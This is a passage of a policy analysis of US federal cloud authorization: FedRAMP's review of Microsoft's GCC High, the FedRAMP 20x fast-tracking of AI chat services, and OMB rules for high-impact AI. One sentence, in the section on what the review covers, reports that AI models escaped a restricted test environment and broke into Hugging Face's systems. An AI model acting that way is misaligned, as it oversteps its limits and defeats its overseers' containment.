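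The sponsor reviewed the package, had the provider and the firm deal with any problems, weighed the remaining risk and issued an ATO for the service itself, a practice FedRAMP now tells agencies not to follow. FedRAMP's own staff then reviewed the test plan and the test report for the first time. After the provider had fixed anything the staff objected to, the staff designated the service "FedRAMP authorized". The FedRAMP Marketplace, a public website, lists authorized services and those still under review.

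A second agency could then obtain the package, decide whether the risk was acceptable for its own use and issue its own ATO without ordering new tests. The provider had to keep showing that its controls worked by reporting on vulnerabilities and incidents and undergoing periodic reassessment, a process FedRAMP calls continuous monitoring.

According to *Reforming FedRAMP* (2020), by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, FedRAMP's guidance allowed 16 to 18 weeks for the agency route. The sponsor could start using the service as soon as it signed the ATO, before FedRAMP's staff finished their review.

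### The Joint Authorization Board and its replacement

The other route went through the Joint Authorization Board (JAB), made up of the chief information officers of the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security and GSA. Providers submitted business cases, and the board chose which services to review based partly on how many agencies already used them. An assessment firm had to report that the service was ready, which was optional on the agency route, before testing it in full. If the board was satisfied after its own in-depth review, it issued a provisional ATO. ITIF points out that FISMA still required each agency to make its own decision about the risk.

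Congress wrote FedRAMP into law with the FedRAMP Authorization Act of December 2022, which also replaced the JAB with the FedRAMP Board. The board has up to seven senior officials or experts from the same three departments and any others that OMB chooses. It sets security requirements, but OMB doesn't expect it to approve individual packages.

OMB's *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program* (2024), or M-24-15, set out who would approve services instead. A single agency may still authorize a service, and any group of agencies may now do so jointly. FedRAMP's director may also sign a "program authorization" for a service that has no sponsor but that several agencies would probably use. OMB left FedRAMP to decide, with each provider, what to call the JAB's existing approvals. FedRAMP says on its website that OMB's memo replaced the old program "in its entirety" with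 a new one of the same name. FedRAMP has since added a faster process, 20x. Will (2026) reports in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* that Perplexity gained the first full 20x certification at a level close to the old "moderate".

### What the presumption of adequacy requires

Under the Act, GSA grants authorizations and sets yearly measures of the speed and quality of assessments. Before an agency starts work on an authorization, it must check whether the service already has one. It must use existing assessments "to the extent practicable" and send GSA a copy of any ATO based on them. These provisions expire on December 23, 2027 unless Congress extends them.

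Under the presumption of adequacy in the U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*, the assessment of security controls in a FedRAMP package "shall be presumed adequate for use in an agency authorization to operate". An agency must therefore presume that the assessment is good enough, but not that the product is. For example, a thorough assessment can report that a provider is slow to fix known flaws. The benefits office's department could accept that finding without new tests and still refuse an ATO because the risk is too high for claimants' files. OMB blurs this difference in one passage of M-24-15 by describing an authorized product's security posture as "presumptively adequate" for agencies.

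OMB says the presumption applies only when an agency uses a package at or below the impact level that the assessment covered, so a moderate authorization is not enough for a high-impact system. The presumption also lasts only while the provider keeps up continuous monitoring.

An agency can overcome the presumption in two ways. It can show a "demonstrable need" for security beyond what the package covers, for example because a law that applies to its use of the product requires an extra control. Under the statute, this need must concern "a particular control implementation", so general unease about a supplier is not enough. Or the agency can find the package "wholly or substantially deficient" for authorizing the product. It must then record its reasons in the new package and tell FedRAMP. The FedRAMP director decides whether the agency's extra needs justify more work by FedRAMP.

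Each agency must still issue its own ATO, because the Act does not change agencies' duties under FISMA. Under M-24-15, the FedRAMP director decides how much risk is acceptable for a service to be called FedRAMP authorized, and each agency's official decides how much is acceptable for that agency. The memo also leaves agencies responsible for meeting their own privacy requirements, which a FedRAMP authorization does not replace.

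The rules make accepting a package much easier than questioning it, because only an official who wants more than the package provides has to identify a specific need or defect and defend it in writing. This prevents agencies from repeating tests out of habit, but it also encourages officials to defer to the first review, which makes a second review worth little.

### What the auditors found

GAO counted how often the 24 major agencies used FedRAMP authorizations, including those they had sponsored themselves. The total rose from 390 in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019 and 1,478 in April 2023. GAO reported the second increase as 60%, but the average yearly increase fell from about 257 uses in the first period to about 147 in the second. Six agencies had at least 100 uses each, and 13 had fewer than 50.

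By April 2023 FedRAMP had authorized 300 services, so the 24 agencies' 1,478 uses averaged about five per service. Even if every service had a sponsor among those agencies, at least 1,178 of the uses relied on a review that someone else had done.

The savings are harder to establish. Five of the six agencies GAO questioned estimated what it cost them to sponsor a service between 2020 and 2022. Most estimates fell between $69,000 and $400,000, but they ranged from about $12,000 to $706,000. The Department of Veterans Affairs put its average at $380,000 and the Small Business Administration at $18,000. The sixth agency, the Department of Labor, had not tracked its costs. Eight providers reported spending between $300,000 and $3.7 million each, and $12.4 million in total.

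These figures are not comparable, because two agencies included the cost of authorizing their own systems that used the service, and four providers left out their own labor. The Department of Health and Human Services reported an average of $69,000 for most of its estimates. At that rate, a sponsor's review for each of the 1,178 repeat uses would have cost agencies roughly another $81 million, or $448 million at the Veterans Affairs figure. The actual saving must be smaller, because an agency that reuses a package still has to read it and authorize its own system. GAO found that OMB could not tell whether FedRAMP was reducing costs, because OMB had never asked agencies to report the cost of sponsorship separately.

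GAO collected complaints about delays but did not measure how long reviews took. One provider said the JAB had ignored requests for an update for several months. Officials at the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services said FedRAMP was slow to review packages after the agency had issued its ATO. Agencies also complained that some providers answered slowly or lacked complete documents. GAO questioned only six agencies and 13 providers, two of which did not respond, and warned that their experiences might not be typical.

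Some providers could not find a sponsor. Agencies told them they wanted to use the service but didn't want to pay for the first review. As in Ting's model, each agency had a reason to leave the work to another. Five of the six agencies told GAO they lacked the money, staff or time to sponsor a provider.

GAO also found agencies using cloud services that FedRAMP had not authorized, although OMB had required them to use the program since 2011. Nine agencies, including GSA, which runs FedRAMP, reported such services to OMB for the last three months of 2022. Another 14 reported using only authorized services. These figures exclude the Department of Defense. The 14 must have included the Treasury and Veterans Affairs, but both told GAO that they had used unauthorized services, some because they met a special need and others because they predated FedRAMP. The answers may differ because GAO did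 not limit its question to one quarter, but GAO had also found that OMB was not ensuring that agencies' reports were complete and accurate.

In December 2019, GAO recommended that OMB monitor agencies' use of FedRAMP and hold them accountable for using it. OMB and GSA wrote a process for this in September 2023 but had not fully put it into practice when GAO reported again in January 2024. In the 2019 audit, almost half of the 24 agencies said that FedRAMP had improved the security of their data, but the audit also found gaps in agencies' reviews. According to ProPublica, FedRAMP went on to authorize many services whose packages lacked details. FedRAMP's staff then began to examine new packages more closely, and Microsoft's was one of the first to arrive after that change.

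### GCC High: five years of review

Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) is a version of Microsoft's Office 365 email and office software for sensitive government work. In March 2026, ProPublica published an investigation of how GCC High obtained a FedRAMP authorization. ProPublica drew on internal memos, emails, meeting minutes, and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors, some of whom spoke anonymously.

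The Justice Department sponsored GCC High. An assessment firm tested it, and the department evaluated it. In early 2020 Melinda Rogers, then the department's deputy chief information officer, approved it and soon deployed it throughout the department. The package reached FedRAMP that April.

FedRAMP requires providers to encrypt data while it travels between servers. The reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing how each service in GCC High did this. Microsoft replied that this was too difficult, so the reviewers asked it to start with Exchange Online, the email service. Months later Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that did not show where data was encrypted and decrypted along the way. The reviewers never got this level of detail from Microsoft, even for Exchange, though they said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied it.

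The reviewers could not tell whether GCC High sent data unprotected. One told Justice officials that the team could not "even quantify the unknowns", and that whenever the team had managed to see inside one of the system's "black boxes", it had found a problem.

FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review in October 2023, after 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions, and told Microsoft to start again if it still wanted an authorization. Chinese hackers had recently broken into GCC, a cheaper Microsoft service that FedRAMP had authorized, and after a call with the White House, Conrad believed it would support a firm stance. At a meeting in December, Microsoft's representative, John Bergin, argued that FedRAMP should accept the findings of the assessment firm and the Justice Department. Rogers, by then the department's chief information officer, backed Bergin and criticized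 FedRAMP's work, according to two people who attended.

Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review with a new team. The team set aside the argument over diagrams and looked at other evidence from Microsoft. It finished reviewing only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams, and found fundamental problems in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. In its summary, the team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP nevertheless authorized GCC High on December 26, 2024, four years and eight months after receiving the package.

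According to the summary, the team authorized GCC High because a refusal would affect agencies that already used it. The team judged it a "better value" to authorize the service with conditions and keep overseeing it. The Justice and Energy departments now rely on GCC High. Before the authorization, Microsoft had also named the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the Treasury as agencies with ATOs for the service, and advertised that Office 365 had "equivalency" with FedRAMP's high level. Defense contractors such as Boeing had bought GCC High because the Pentagon required their cloud services to meet FedRAMP standards, and some worried that without an authorization they were breaking the rules.

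In a cover report attached to the package, FedRAMP listed the package's deficiencies and warned of unknown risks. It advised agencies to study the package carefully and ask Microsoft any questions.

### Who pays the assessors

The firms that test cloud services for FedRAMP are supposed to be independent, but the provider chooses and pays them. A firm that reports too many problems may lose the client to a competitor. One provider told GAO that it was hard to find an assessor that "aligned with their priorities and budget", and another said that an assessor's interpretation of the requirements could greatly increase the provider's costs. Providers therefore have a financial reason to look for a lenient firm.

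Two firms assessed GCC High, first Coalfire and then Kratos. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that in 2020 both firms privately admitted it was difficult or impossible to get the information they needed from Microsoft. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share in confidence any criticism they were unwilling to put in an official report. These conversations gave the reviewers useful warnings, but an agency that read only the package would not have seen those warnings. FedRAMP later placed Kratos under a corrective action plan because it thought the firm should have pressed Microsoft harder.

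Kratos disputes this account. It told ProPublica that it would never approve a product it could not fully vet, that Microsoft had submitted all the diagrams FedRAMP required, and that its talks with FedRAMP were ordinary cooperation. Kratos disagreed with the corrective action but gave some assessors more training. Coalfire declined to answer questions. Microsoft said it knew of no private warnings. GSA said paying assessors in this way creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards, and that assessors should put problems in their formal findings.

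GSA's answer relies on auditors to resist the incentive, but FedRAMP had the confidential channel because it expected that some would not. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) applies the lesson to AI, where agencies are again relying on providers so that they can adopt a new technology quickly. Congress has addressed a different threat to assessors' independence, foreign influence. The Act requires assessors to declare foreign ownership, influence or control every year and to report changes of foreign ownership or control within 48 hours, but its sections on assessors contain no rule about who should pay them. The government could hire the assessors itself and bill the providers, so that providers would no longer choose the firm and taxpayers would not pay the fee.

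### The replies of Microsoft and GSA

Microsoft told ProPublica that it had supplied comprehensive documentation and fixed problems where it could. Bergin conceded that the company's drawings always lacked something but blamed FedRAMP for never setting a standard for them. That complaint has some merit, although the reviewers say they gave Microsoft a template and that its competitors had no difficulty.

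Microsoft also replied publicly. In the post *Built on Trust*, Lorimer (2026), the vice president responsible for Office 365 engineering, called the reporting flawed and described the authorization as the result of a "comprehensive and exhaustive technical review" by agencies, assessors and FedRAMP. Lorimer added, correctly, that plans to fix outstanding problems are a normal part of an authorization and that agency officials make the final decision to accept the risk. But Lorimer did not mention the data flow diagrams, and FedRAMP's share of the review can hardly have been exhaustive if the last team reached only two services, as the documents ProPublica saw indicate.

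GSA did not answer ProPublica's written questions about GCC High. It did say that FedRAMP's role is to make sure agencies have enough information to decide which risks to take, "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". On this view, FedRAMP should describe a product's risks, including those that remain, and leave each agency to accept or refuse them.

This fits the Act's wording fairly well, since the presumption covers the assessment and not the product. It fits less well with M-24-15, in which OMB wrote that FedRAMP must be an expert program able to "analyze and validate" providers' security claims. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who helped write the memo, told ProPublica that after a security failure the public would not expect FedRAMP to call itself "a paper-pusher".

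Even by GSA's standard, the authorization of GCC High is hard to defend. In their summary, the reviewers wrote that the missing documentation would "impair the ability to make informed risk decisions", which FedRAMP is supposed to inform. An agency could probably have cited the cover report as evidence that the package was substantially deficient. It would then have had to get the documentation from Microsoft, which FedRAMP had failed to do in almost five years. Many agencies lack the staff for much easier reviews. In a more recent audit of how agencies secure their own cloud systems, GAO made 12 recommendations to the State Department, Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration to complete key security practices.

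ProPublica reports that FedRAMP has since shrunk to about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade, after cuts by the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency. The cuts may weaken its oversight of the conditions it set for Microsoft, but they can't explain the authorization, which came before them.

### Where the failure lay

FedRAMP's reviewers noticed the problem. They asked about encryption in 2020, and two teams under different directors reached much the same judgment. FedRAMP's failure was leaving an unanswered request open for three years. If it had refused the package after six months, far fewer agencies would have had to change their plans.

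The Justice Department's earlier decision looks weaker in hindsight. The department had a rule that only US citizens could help maintain its systems, and it chose GCC High partly to comply. In 2025 it learned from ProPublica's reporting that Microsoft was using engineers based in China to service its cloud systems, including GCC High. Microsoft, which has ended the practice, acknowledges that the security plan it gave the department did not mention foreign engineers, but says it told officials about them before 2020. A department's own reviewers should be best at checking a requirement specific to that department, and here they either missed the problem or failed to act on it. However, the department considered the cloud an improvement on old government data centers, and ProPublica does not trace any break-in to the gaps that FedRAMP found.

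The department followed the proper order when it adopted GCC High before FedRAMP had reviewed it, because the agency route required a sponsor's ATO first. The main fault was that the process put the agency's decision before the central one, so every month of delay made it harder for FedRAMP to refuse.

A simple calculation shows why. Let B be an agency's benefit from using a service, L the loss it should expect from the security risk, and S the cost of removing the service once staff depend on it. Before deployment, the agency should refuse the service if L is greater than B. Afterwards, it should remove the service only if L is greater than B + S. Suppose B is $3 million, L is $5 million and S is $4 million. Using the service would cost the agency a net $2 million, so a reviewer should refuse it at the start. After deployment, removing it would cost $4 million to avoid that $2 million loss,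 so a reviewer with the same evidence should let it stay.

The number of agencies does not affect this comparison. If 20 agencies use the service, the cost of removing it and the expected loss from keeping it are both 20 times as great. FedRAMP's argument that a refusal would affect "multiple agencies" therefore supports letting those agencies keep GCC High only if each would find it very costly to leave. The argument gives no reason to recommend the service to an agency that has not yet bought it, because S is zero for that agency.

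A full authorization treated existing and prospective users alike. FedRAMP could have let existing users continue under conditions while withholding the label that attracts new ones. OMB had provided for something close to this in M-24-15, issued five months earlier, which allows the FedRAMP Board to create designations short of a full authorization. The cover report did distinguish the product from a normal authorized one, but only officials who opened the package and read the report would have seen the distinction.

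ProPublica reported that other agencies had also taken the Justice Department's ATO as a sign that GCC High met federal standards. The Marketplace reinforced this impression by listing the service as "in process" while FedRAMP's questions remained unanswered. Agencies that seemed to trust the product independently may have been relying largely on the Justice Department, which had itself relied on an assessor that Microsoft paid.

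Reviewing a service centrally before any agency deploys it would avoid this, and program authorizations make that possible. But the Justice Department would then have waited almost five years for the service, with its data in facilities that it considered worse. A deadline would have smaller drawbacks. If FedRAMP could not get the evidence it needed within, say, a year, the service would leave the Marketplace and no other agency could rely on its package, but the sponsor could keep its own ATO.

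Under a related procedure in OMB's M-24-15, an agency may try a new cloud service on a temporary authorization for up to 12 months. The authorization then ends unless the provider is still in the process of obtaining a full one. That exception would have covered GCC High, which was in that process, at least on paper, for most of the time between April 2020 and December 2024.

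## Fast approval of AI chat services under FedRAMP 20x

In March 2025, three months after FedRAMP authorized GCC High, GSA launched a new review process called FedRAMP 20x. GSA wanted more automation, less bureaucracy and quicker decisions, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025). In August 2025, FedRAMP began prioritizing AI chat services.

### Automated checks in place of long documents

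Under 20x, a provider applies directly to FedRAMP and needs no agency sponsor. GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) presents this as a way to get AI services to agencies sooner. Applying directly also avoids the order of decisions that caused trouble with GCC High, although FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use* points out that agencies may still issue their own approvals before FedRAMP does.

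A traditional security plan explained in prose how the provider met each control. 20x replaces most of this with Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of what a secure service should achieve. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) calls for automated testing of changes throughout deployment. The provider must show that its service meets the indicators, largely with evidence collected by software.

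FedRAMP's *20x Key Security Indicators* (2025) argued that automated checks could do most of the assessment of a "simple cloud-native" service, one built for the cloud from the start. The argument is weaker for a product like Microsoft's GCC High. People familiar with Microsoft's technology told ProPublica that decades-old code made the company's cloud services hard to map.

For services comparable to the old moderate level, the provider must repeatedly check each indicator by at least two automated methods, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026). The second method doesn't help if both use the same incomplete list of servers. The provider has much of the control over the quality of the checks, since Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* reports that FedRAMP largely expects providers to define and justify their own security methods.

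The provider also submits a record of its security decisions instead of a plan. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says certification should reflect the results of those decisions and calls providers' plans "not particularly relevant". A list of accepted weaknesses replaces the old schedule for fixing them, because providers had mostly used the schedules to accept weaknesses for long periods anyway. The new list makes this practice explicit, but an agency that reads it can no longer assume the weaknesses will be fixed.

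After certification, providers must keep supplying evidence through quarterly reports, and they can lose their certification if they stop meeting the continuing requirements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. FedRAMP also expects them to mitigate serious flaws in internet-exposed systems within two to four days. Waterman, FedRAMP's director, said in July 2026 that companies unable to fix dangerous flaws quickly should not be allowed to sell to agencies, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026).

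In 2026 FedRAMP replaced its low, moderate and high levels with four certification classes. Will gives the number of 20x certifications in each class at the start of November, with separate counts for the pilot and for the full rules published in June.

| Class | Closest old level | 20x certifications |
|---|---|---|
| A | None (entry level) | 7 |
| B | Low | 12 from the pilot, none under the full rules |
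| C | Moderate | About 14 from the pilot, 1 under the full rules |
| D | High | None |

Class A requires much less than the other classes. Under FedRAMP's (2026) certification rules, a provider can qualify with a recent commercial security audit (SOC 2 Type II) plus evidence on a few FedRAMP rules and seven indicators. A further check by a FedRAMP-recognized assessor is optional when the provider applies. In July, FedRAMP (2026) described the classes as a way for providers to increase their investment and the level of assurance as agencies' interest grows. The early customers of a Class A product therefore have the least assurance.

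FedRAMP also hopes the new names will stop people from mistaking its approval for "a blanket risk acceptance" covering the whole government. But officials who wanted to treat the old label as permission can treat "certified" the same way.

### How chatbots got priority

On August 12, 2025, the Chief Information Officers Council, which brings together agencies' technology chiefs, wrote to the FedRAMP Board. It "urgently requested" priority for conversational AI that federal workers would use routinely, according to GSA. FedRAMP published its criteria six days later. To qualify, as FedRAMP sets out, a service must

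- offer business features such as single sign-on, automatic management of user accounts, access according to a person's role, and live usage statistics;
- keep customers' data separate, and keep anything a model learns from that data inside the customer's environment unless the customer agrees otherwise;
- show demand from at least five of the 24 large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, or have the council's specific recommendation;
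- be available through GSA's main purchasing schedule;
- be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months.

The demand test directs scarce reviewers to products that many agencies would otherwise have to examine separately. These are also the products whose faults would affect the most agencies. The criteria don't cover what the five agencies want the chatbot for, so demand from five press offices could satisfy the test for a product that a benefits office then adopts.

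FedRAMP promised the chosen providers extra help before they applied, and more afterwards "to encourage adoption". The office that judges whether the evidence is adequate therefore also promotes the use of the services it authorizes. Heimann found the same double pressure at NASA and the FDA. GSA also acknowledged that the focus on quick authorizations would delay FedRAMP's other projects.

### From ChatGPT to Perplexity

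FedRAMP had already tried a simpler version of 20x. According to its *20x Phase 1 Recap*, FedRAMP received 26 complete packages between May 30 and August 18, 2025, and granted the first Low pilot authorizations in late July. It reviewed only 13 of the 26 in that phase, partly because of unexpected demand and partly because the government shut down from October 1 until mid-November.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise became the first service on the priority list on September 2. OpenAI planned to complete a Low authorization by early November. In December, FedRAMP (2025) reported that three AI services had met the priority criteria and would probably finish in January. FedRAMP's Marketplace entry dates OpenAI's certification from January 9, 2026, a little over four months after ChatGPT joined the list. Perplexity, which makes an AI search service, was certified at the same level on February 1, according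 to FedRAMP's Marketplace page *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform*.

For these first AI authorizations, FedRAMP assessed the services itself, which it had never done before. This removed the conflict of interest that arises when a provider chooses and pays its own assessor. But it also meant that the office that tested each service decided whether its own tests were good enough, without a separate opinion.

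A Low authorization would be of little use to the benefits office, because its claimant files probably need at least the Moderate level. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced a Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and for its API, which agencies can use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. OpenAI suggested case management tools and citizen services as possible uses, and said that use remained subject to "each agency's policies and authorization decisions".

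OpenAI's approval came from the pilot. Perplexity was the first to obtain Class C certification under the full rules. Its status is dated October 28, and FedRAMP announced it on November 2. An outside firm, 360 Advanced, did the assessment. The certification has no fixed end date but depends on continued compliance, and from January 2027 an independent assessor must examine every indicator at least once a year.

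Nearly 100 other products had begun the process by then, including some from Anthropic. In October FedRAMP proposed requirements for a Class D pilot. As of the end of November, the latest public notices from FedRAMP (2026) were dated November 16. They concern changes to that phase of 20x and a pilot for cloud services that agencies provide to one another.

### What the review covers

Even the seven indicators required for Class A show what kind of question the reviewers ask. They cover

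- logs of changes to the service;
- limits on network traffic;
- reviews of staff training;
- automated management of accounts;
- logins without passwords;
- reviews of the procedures for handling incidents;
- protection of information.

Higher classes require more indicators and stronger evidence. All of this is useful to the benefits office, which wants to keep former employees from reading claimants' medical details.

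20x checks security more often than FedRAMP's older reviews did, but it still leaves agencies to judge accuracy, bias, lawfulness and fitness for a task. In its December letter to the board, FedRAMP described the purpose of the AI reviews as giving agencies the right information to assess "their particular use cases". But the information in the package is about security, so it supports only part of that assessment.

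The review also excludes much of the provider's conduct. Waterman's warning about slow repairs followed an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which AI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. FedRAMP assesses only resources that can directly affect customers' information, so it would probably not assess a separate research environment.

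The outside audits promised under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence might reach such an environment, but they concern the company, so an auditor could find OpenAI's controls excellent without learning anything about how the benefits office uses ChatGPT. AI companies signed the accord, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on September 29, 2026. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic but not Perplexity, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later.

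### When the model changes

A supplier can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing its name, login page or contract. The older procedure required advance approval for significant changes to an authorized service. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, complained in 2023 that approval took four to 12 months. OMB's M-24-15 then told FedRAMP to let providers make changes without advance approval. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) defends the new procedure on the grounds that it reduces work for agencies and gives the government new capabilities "without undue delay".

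FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts most changes into three types. Routine maintenance needs no notice. For an "adaptive" change, the provider must notify agencies within 10 business days after finishing it. For a "transformative" change, the provider must give notice at least 30 business days before starting, send final plans at least 10 business days before starting, and report again afterwards. FedRAMP recommends but does not require an outside review of transformative changes that need human judgment.

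Adding a model to an approved AI service is an adaptive change if it does not expose federal data to new services. A new AI feature that handles federal data differently, for instance by training on it, is transformative. FedRAMP's examples do not mention replacing one model with another, but a provider could reasonably treat that as adaptive too, since that category includes swapping one component for a similar one. FedRAMP's 2025 draft guidance made the provider "solely responsible" for classifying a change, and under the current rules the provider must keep records of its reasoning for FedRAMP to inspect. The notification rules apply to Classes B, C and D but are not among the mandatory rules for Class A.

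The distinction makes sense for security, because a new model on the same servers may expose no more data than the old one. But the new model can have a different error rate, which matters to the benefits office. The office handles 50,000 claims a year, or about 200 each working day, so it could process 2,000 claims with a new model before the notice arrives. Suppose the new model makes a serious error in one of every 25 answers on these claims, compared with one in 50 for the old model. It would give 80 faulty answers instead of 40. If caseworkers catch three in four, 20 people would receive a wrong decision instead of 10.

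New models are often better, and an agency that had to wait a year for each one would suffer from the old model's mistakes. But a model that is better on average can still be worse at one task. The benefits office can protect itself by keeping a set of old claims with known answers and testing the model on them whenever it changes. The office would also need a contract that promises advance notice or lets it stay on the old model while it tests, because FedRAMP's rules for adaptive changes provide neither.

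### Shared access and government-wide purchasing

Besides speeding up approval, GSA has made the products easier to try and cheaper to buy. In August 2025 it launched USAi, a shared platform where agencies can try AI models from several companies. GSA says agencies pay nothing up front, can compare tools side by side without exposing sensitive data, and get dashboards that show performance and track uses. GSA removed Anthropic's Claude from the platform in 2026. GSA also negotiated discounts under its OneGov program, which by late August 2025 included agreements with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk.

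USAi could improve agencies' judgment by letting them compare models. An agency with few specialists can find out that two models give different answers about the same benefit rule, which it would not learn from one vendor's demonstration. However, the most useful test for the benefits office uses real claims. Because the platform is for experiments without sensitive data, the office would first have to remove everything that identifies the claimants. That takes work, and the cleaned files may lack the untidy details that cause errors.

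Low prices also make testing harder to justify. If a chatbot costs an office $500,000 a year and a proper test costs $50,000, the test adds a tenth to the bill and a manager can easily justify it. If the chatbot is almost free, the test is most of the cost of adopting it, and skipping it looks like a sensible way to save money, even though a wrong answer would do claimants the same harm. A cheap product is also easier to abandon, at least until staff depend on it.

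Central officials have mostly encouraged acceptance. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, told vendors in September 2025 that putting the presumption of adequacy into practice "means agencies will accept the work you've already done". This is a fair account of the law on the security assessment, but a busy official could easily hear it as advice to accept the product. To help agencies look more closely, FedRAMP planned to have its assessors review the AI packages with the officials who sign ATOs, while the provider answered their concerns. It also told the board that OMB expected agencies across the government to adopt such tools rapidly.

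It is hard to tell whether agencies now assess less, because the figures are poor. OpenAI's Marketplace entry showed one agency authorization in August 2026, and Perplexity's showed three in early November. Yet FedRAMP said that month that agencies were already using pilot products widely, though it admitted that it lacked the data to show this. If they were, agencies may have signed ATOs without sending in the copies the law requires, or may be using the services under approvals that the count leaves out. Some may have skipped authorization. Only the last would show that easy access had replaced agencies' own judgment, and the public count does not indicate which of these happened. The count also became less informative in July, when FedRAMP (2026) stopped displaying how often agencies reuse each certification.

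In 2024, before 20x, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, said that several agencies already sponsored none of the cloud services they used and left both the first review and the later monitoring to other agencies. Cheap chatbots add to the services that such agencies can adopt by relying on others' reviews.

### More approvals from a smaller office

FedRAMP (2025) says it was "operating in crisis" in late 2024, when final authorizations were taking more than a year and nearly 90 services were waiting. Only a little more than 350 services had completed the process in 13 years, or about 27 a year. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, FedRAMP granted 131 traditional authorizations and 13 under the 20x pilot, and it cut its final review to less than 30 days. Agencies also issued 350 new ATOs that reused an existing review.

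FedRAMP approved AI chat services quickly in a year when its budget fell from $22 million to $11 million. It also lost about 50 people and had 20 left in July 2025, before new hiring brought it to 28. Former staff told ProPublica that the program had become little more than a rubber stamp for industry.

Automation can't explain most of the increase, since more than nine in ten of the year's authorizations went through the traditional process. FedRAMP gives two other reasons: it moved nearly all its staff to the backlog, and the FedRAMP Board allowed final reviewers to concentrate on whether agencies had enough information, "instead of FedRAMP trying to eliminate all risk". Clearing the backlog had become the overriding priority by December 2024, when FedRAMP authorized GCC High with a warning attached. Part of the speed therefore came from checking whether agencies had enough information,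 which is easier than judging the risk, and leaving that judgment to agencies. This division of work is reasonable if agencies have the staff to do their share, but many do not.

GSA responds to critics by repeating that FedRAMP's job is to inform agencies and by saying that the program now has stronger oversight. A change made in July 2026 supports the claim about oversight. The Marketplace now marks products under a corrective action plan and gives some the status "FedRAMP Certified (In Remediation)". A warning like the one about GCC High, which only readers of the package would have seen, can now appear in the Marketplace, where buyers look first.

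In September 2025, FedRAMP called its ability to hire and keep qualified people its biggest risk. Nearly ten permanent posts were vacant during a federal hiring freeze. Quarterly reporting will add to the work. About 500 certified services would produce 2,000 reports a year, or 47 for each staff member even if FedRAMP reached its target of 43 people. It hopes to certify thousands of services. Software can flag a missed deadline or a failed check in those reports, but a person still has to decide whether the provider's explanation is good enough and press the provider if it isn't.

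## High-impact AI and the federal inventories: each agency judges its own uses

In memorandum M-25-21, issued on April 3, 2025, OMB set rules for the judgments about AI that FedRAMP's security review leaves to agencies. The agency that wants to use a system decides whether OMB's minimum safeguards apply, and nobody outside the agency has to agree.

### What makes a use high-impact

OMB calls AI high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on

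- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs;
- access to critical government resources or services;
- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets or resources, including sensitive and classified information.

OMB also lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, predicting whether an offender will reoffend, assessing foreign nationals who want to enter the country, deciding benefit claims, detecting fraud against government services, and screening job applicants.

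The presumption covers only AI that already serves as a principal basis for a decision, so an agency must first decide whether its use meets that test, which is the hardest part of the definition. The memo does not define "principal basis". Human oversight alone does not take a use out of the high-impact category.

An agency can rebut the presumption on its own. An official writes down why a listed use does not meet the definition and notifies the Chief AI Officer, who may overrule the official at any time. The agency must publish a summary of each determination with its justification and give the determination to OMB on request.

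### The safeguards and the ways around them

If a use remains high-impact, the agency must

1. test the system before deployment;
2. complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights;
3. monitor the system for harmful effects;
4. train the people who operate it;
5. provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
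6. offer affected people a human review and an appeal, when appropriate;
7. let users and the public give feedback.

Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to put these practices in place. After that they had to stop any high-impact use that did not comply. But agencies have several ways to keep a system running without all seven safeguards.

| Route | Who decides | What the agency must produce |
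|---|---|---|
| Classify the use as "not high-impact" | The agency | No justification in the inventory |
| Rebut the presumption for a listed use | An appropriate official, who notifies the Chief AI Officer | A written determination and a public summary |
| Run the use as a pilot | The Chief AI Officer | A certification that the pilot may proceed, limits on scale and duration, and a choice for participants when possible |
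| Waive a safeguard | The Chief AI Officer, who may not delegate the decision | A risk assessment of the specific system, a report to OMB within 30 days, a public summary and a yearly renewal |

A Chief AI Officer may waive a safeguard only if applying it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The waiver is the most transparent of these routes because the agency has to tell OMB which safeguard it is leaving out. It also takes the most work, so an agency that is short of time has good reason to check first whether it can remove the use from the high-impact category.

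### What OMB kept from the 2024 policy

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, a memorandum that OMB issued in March 2024 under the Biden administration. OMB merged the older memo's two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, into one. Both older categories already depended on whether the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision.

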